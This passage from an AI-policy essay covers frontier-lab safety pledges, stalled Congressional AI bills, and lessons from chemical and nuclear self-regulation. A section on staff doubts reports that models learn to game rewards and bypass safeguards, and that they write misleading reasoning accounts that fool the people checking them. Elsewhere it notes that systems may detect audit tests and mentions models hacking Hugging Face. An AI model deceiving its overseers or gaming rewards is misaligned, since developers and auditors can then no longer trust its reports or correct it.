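Self-interest may still affect which rules a company asks for. The Decoder notes that compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded developers and could keep cheap Chinese open models out of the American market. Hawley objected to proposals, backed by some executives, that would let AI companies cooperate without fear of antitrust law and help write their own regulations. These are good reasons for Congress to draft the rules itself and not leave the details to OpenAI, but they don't justify rejecting testing, since testing would also delay OpenAI's own products.

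In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by contrast, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what models can do. They want to reform institutions and consider society's resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks.

On this view, even a perfectly kept pledge would leave much of the work undone. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is safer against an attack by any developer's AI agent, whether or not that developer signed a pledge. Resilience is less convincing as the main protection against a new pathogen, which could kill many people before institutions adapted. What developers do before releasing a model still matters a great deal for that danger.

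### Doubts among the companies' own staff

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who described a dangerous and fast-widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control. Many employees doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some wanted training to stop, while others thought the problems could be fixed.

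Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that the sources had two main technical worries. The first is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can teach a capable model to get the reward without doing the task properly, and the model may bypass safeguards in the process. The second is that models increasingly hide their reasoning. Developers often look for dangerous behaviour by reading a model's written account of how it reached an answer, but some of the most advanced internal models reportedly produce misleading accounts that satisfy the people checking them.

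Both worries matter for the accord because an auditor who relies on a model's explanations could approve controls that do not work. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that models are becoming harder to oversee as they grow more powerful.

Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases (IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*). In the replies these outlets reported, neither company disputed that staff have such doubts.

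Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. Anonymous accounts from two dozen people cannot show how common that fear is at companies with thousands of staff, especially since worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the report is good evidence that people inside the companies know of problems that outsiders cannot examine. The accord's published terms do not give outside experts the right to blow the whistle on such problems, although Sanger writes that the accord does.

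The staff were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. A law requiring companies to submit models before release would not cover models they never release.

### What happened to the bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who had pressed companies in 2023 to go beyond their pledges, introduced the blocked bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. According to Roll Call, it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to prepare safety plans and give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

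Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the department, and that he would prefer a role for independent judges. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. The Senate did not vote, so his objection does not show that a majority opposed compulsory reviews. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

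Cruz had been negotiating his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Reuters reported that the negotiators were considering a "duty of care", which would require companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions. The commerce secretary could also send in government auditors. In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Warner said the draft concentrated too much on reporting incidents after they happened. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and both Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

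| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill | Set enforceable standards and require government access before release | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |
| Draft by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | Require reasonable precautions; possibly let the government block a release, with a right to challenge this in court | Talks stalled in late September |
| Frontier Act, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | License outside assessors; let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Trahan was rewriting it in November and might proceed without Obernolte, her Republican partner |
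| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | Require a kill switch, which the company would control | Paul blocked it on 16 September |
| Hawley's plan | Make companies liable for recklessly designed agents | Hawley outlined it in late September |
| Ban by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Permanently forbid superintelligence | They announced it on 3 September |

The Frontier Act is the closest of these to the accord, since both depend on outside assessors. Under the bill, however, the government would license the assessors and could act on a serious risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's new version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and would override only weaker state laws.

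Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, as his comments in September suggested he might, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, so about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives would have to join the Democrats.

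Passing federal AI legislation will be difficult but not hopeless. Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory frameworks, but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the new year, but the federal government will probably have to rely mostly on voluntary commitments for at least the first months of 2027.

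### Responsible Care: self-regulation without a penalty

Trump's hope that the companies will police each other has a precedent in the American chemical industry. In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association responded in the late 1980s with the American version of Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Members had to adopt codes of good practice on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. In the early years companies reported on their own progress, and the association did not expel anyone for falling short.

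In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether companies in Responsible Care improved their emissions faster than companies outside it. They used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American law required factories to file with a public register, following about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. To measure improvement, they weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount they would expect from its size and line of business.

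The study found no evidence that the programme helped. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies with worse records than similar firms were more likely to take part, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a respectable label. It is hard to believe that their progress was slow because they had made the easy reductions before the programme began, since they started out dirtier than their peers.

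Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants. In a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds. The most likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, Responsible Care helped companies do what was already in their interest.

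For AI, this suggests that promises will work best against dangers that hurt the developer directly, such as the theft of its model weights, and less well against those that mostly hurt other people, such as a biological attack. AI companies also choose many of their own goals and face no agreed penalty, as chemical companies did under early Responsible Care.

The comparison fails in some respects. The chemical association had well over a hundred members, many of them unknown to the public, while journalists and researchers watch all six signatories of the accord closely, so a neglected promise should be easier to notice. But King and Lenox had a compulsory public record of what every large plant released. AI has no equivalent, so researchers could not repeat their study on the Seoul signatories.

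### Nuclear inspectors with insurers and a regulator behind them

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. Every company that ran a commercial reactor joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of the institute, takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. They also had a financial reason to care about each other's safety, because federal law requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if damages from an accident exceed the responsible plant's own insurance.

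About every two years, the institute sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' reactors, who watch the operators at work, inspect equipment and question managers. They know what a well-run control room looks like and are not easily persuaded by paperwork. The institute then gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5.

The institute does not publish the ratings, but at a private yearly meeting it tells the industry's chief executives how the plants compare. The head of a badly run plant therefore has to face colleagues who may have to pay for an accident there. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor inspection costs money even if there has been no accident.

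The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs the institute's peer pressure with its power to shut down reactors. The institute needed that power at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where its inspectors had criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked once the company needed the commission's permission to restart. The institute told the board that the company's reform plans were inadequate, and senior executives left.

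It is hard to say how much safer the institute made nuclear power, because the commission was also tightening its own rules in the 1980s, when emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Rees's account is better evidence of how peer inspection gained its influence than of how many accidents it prevented.

Like nuclear operators, AI developers can be affected by one another's failures, though to a lesser extent. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, members of Congress responded with bills that would bind all the leading developers. But the American electricity companies that ran nuclear plants in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so they could show visiting engineers everything without losing customers. They could also often recover the cost of improvements through regulated prices. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers and researchers, and a scandal at one may bring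 business to the other.

The inspectors could also compare reactors of a few similar designs that ran for decades, and they broadly agreed on what good operation was. An AI auditor has to judge a system that may be obsolete within months, using tests that the system may detect as tests.

### What made the difference, and what AI has

Two industries are too few to prove a rule, but the contrast between them suggests which conditions matter. The table compares early Responsible Care and the nuclear institute with the AI pledges as of early December 2026.

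| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | AI pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's failure hurts the others | Somewhat | Strongly, by law as well as reputation | Somewhat, though rivals may gain customers |
| Outsiders inspect the work itself | No | Yes | Planned under the accord, with no common method |
| Other companies learn who is doing badly | Little | Yes | No duty to share audits |
| A poor result costs money | No | Yes, through insurance | Not under the pledges |
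| A regulator can act if persuasion fails | Only under separate pollution laws | Yes | In Europe; much less so in the United States |
| All the important companies take part | No | Yes | No; Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord |

The AI pledges do not fully meet any of these conditions. They come closest on inspection, where the accord improves on all earlier pledges. Nuclear ratings are secret too, but an insurer and rival executives use them, and a regulator can close a plant that ignores them. This suggests that the secrecy of the accord's audits is not in itself the problem. Under the accord, however, only directors of the company that paid for the audit are certain to read a bad one.

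Chemical companies also had a powerful regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency. It enforced pollution law but had no part in Responsible Care, so a company that neglected the program's codes risked nothing as long as it obeyed the law. AI could end up in the same position. The European Commission can restrict a dangerous model, but the accord has no provision for sending it the auditors' findings.

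Congress could make frontier developers pay for the risks they create, without setting any technical thresholds, by requiring them to carry insurance against large-scale harm. Insurers would want to see the audits before setting a price. In Larkfield's case, an insurer covering the full $1 trillion would charge at least $10 billion a year for a 1% risk and could charge $5 billion less once the safeguard was in place. Larkfield would then buy the $2 billion safeguard. But nobody can yet calculate the 1%, and no private insurer could pay out $1 trillion. Congress dealt with the payout problem in nuclear power by capping operators' liability, which leaves the public to bear part of the worst losses.

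Peer inspection would be harder to arrange because it requires competitors to examine one another's work. Hawley opposes the antitrust exemption they might need, and he has reason to worry that companies meeting to discuss safety will also discuss prices or product launches. Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by having auditors report to a public body, as Trahan and Obernolte's licensed assessors might, so companies would not have to exchange secrets directly.
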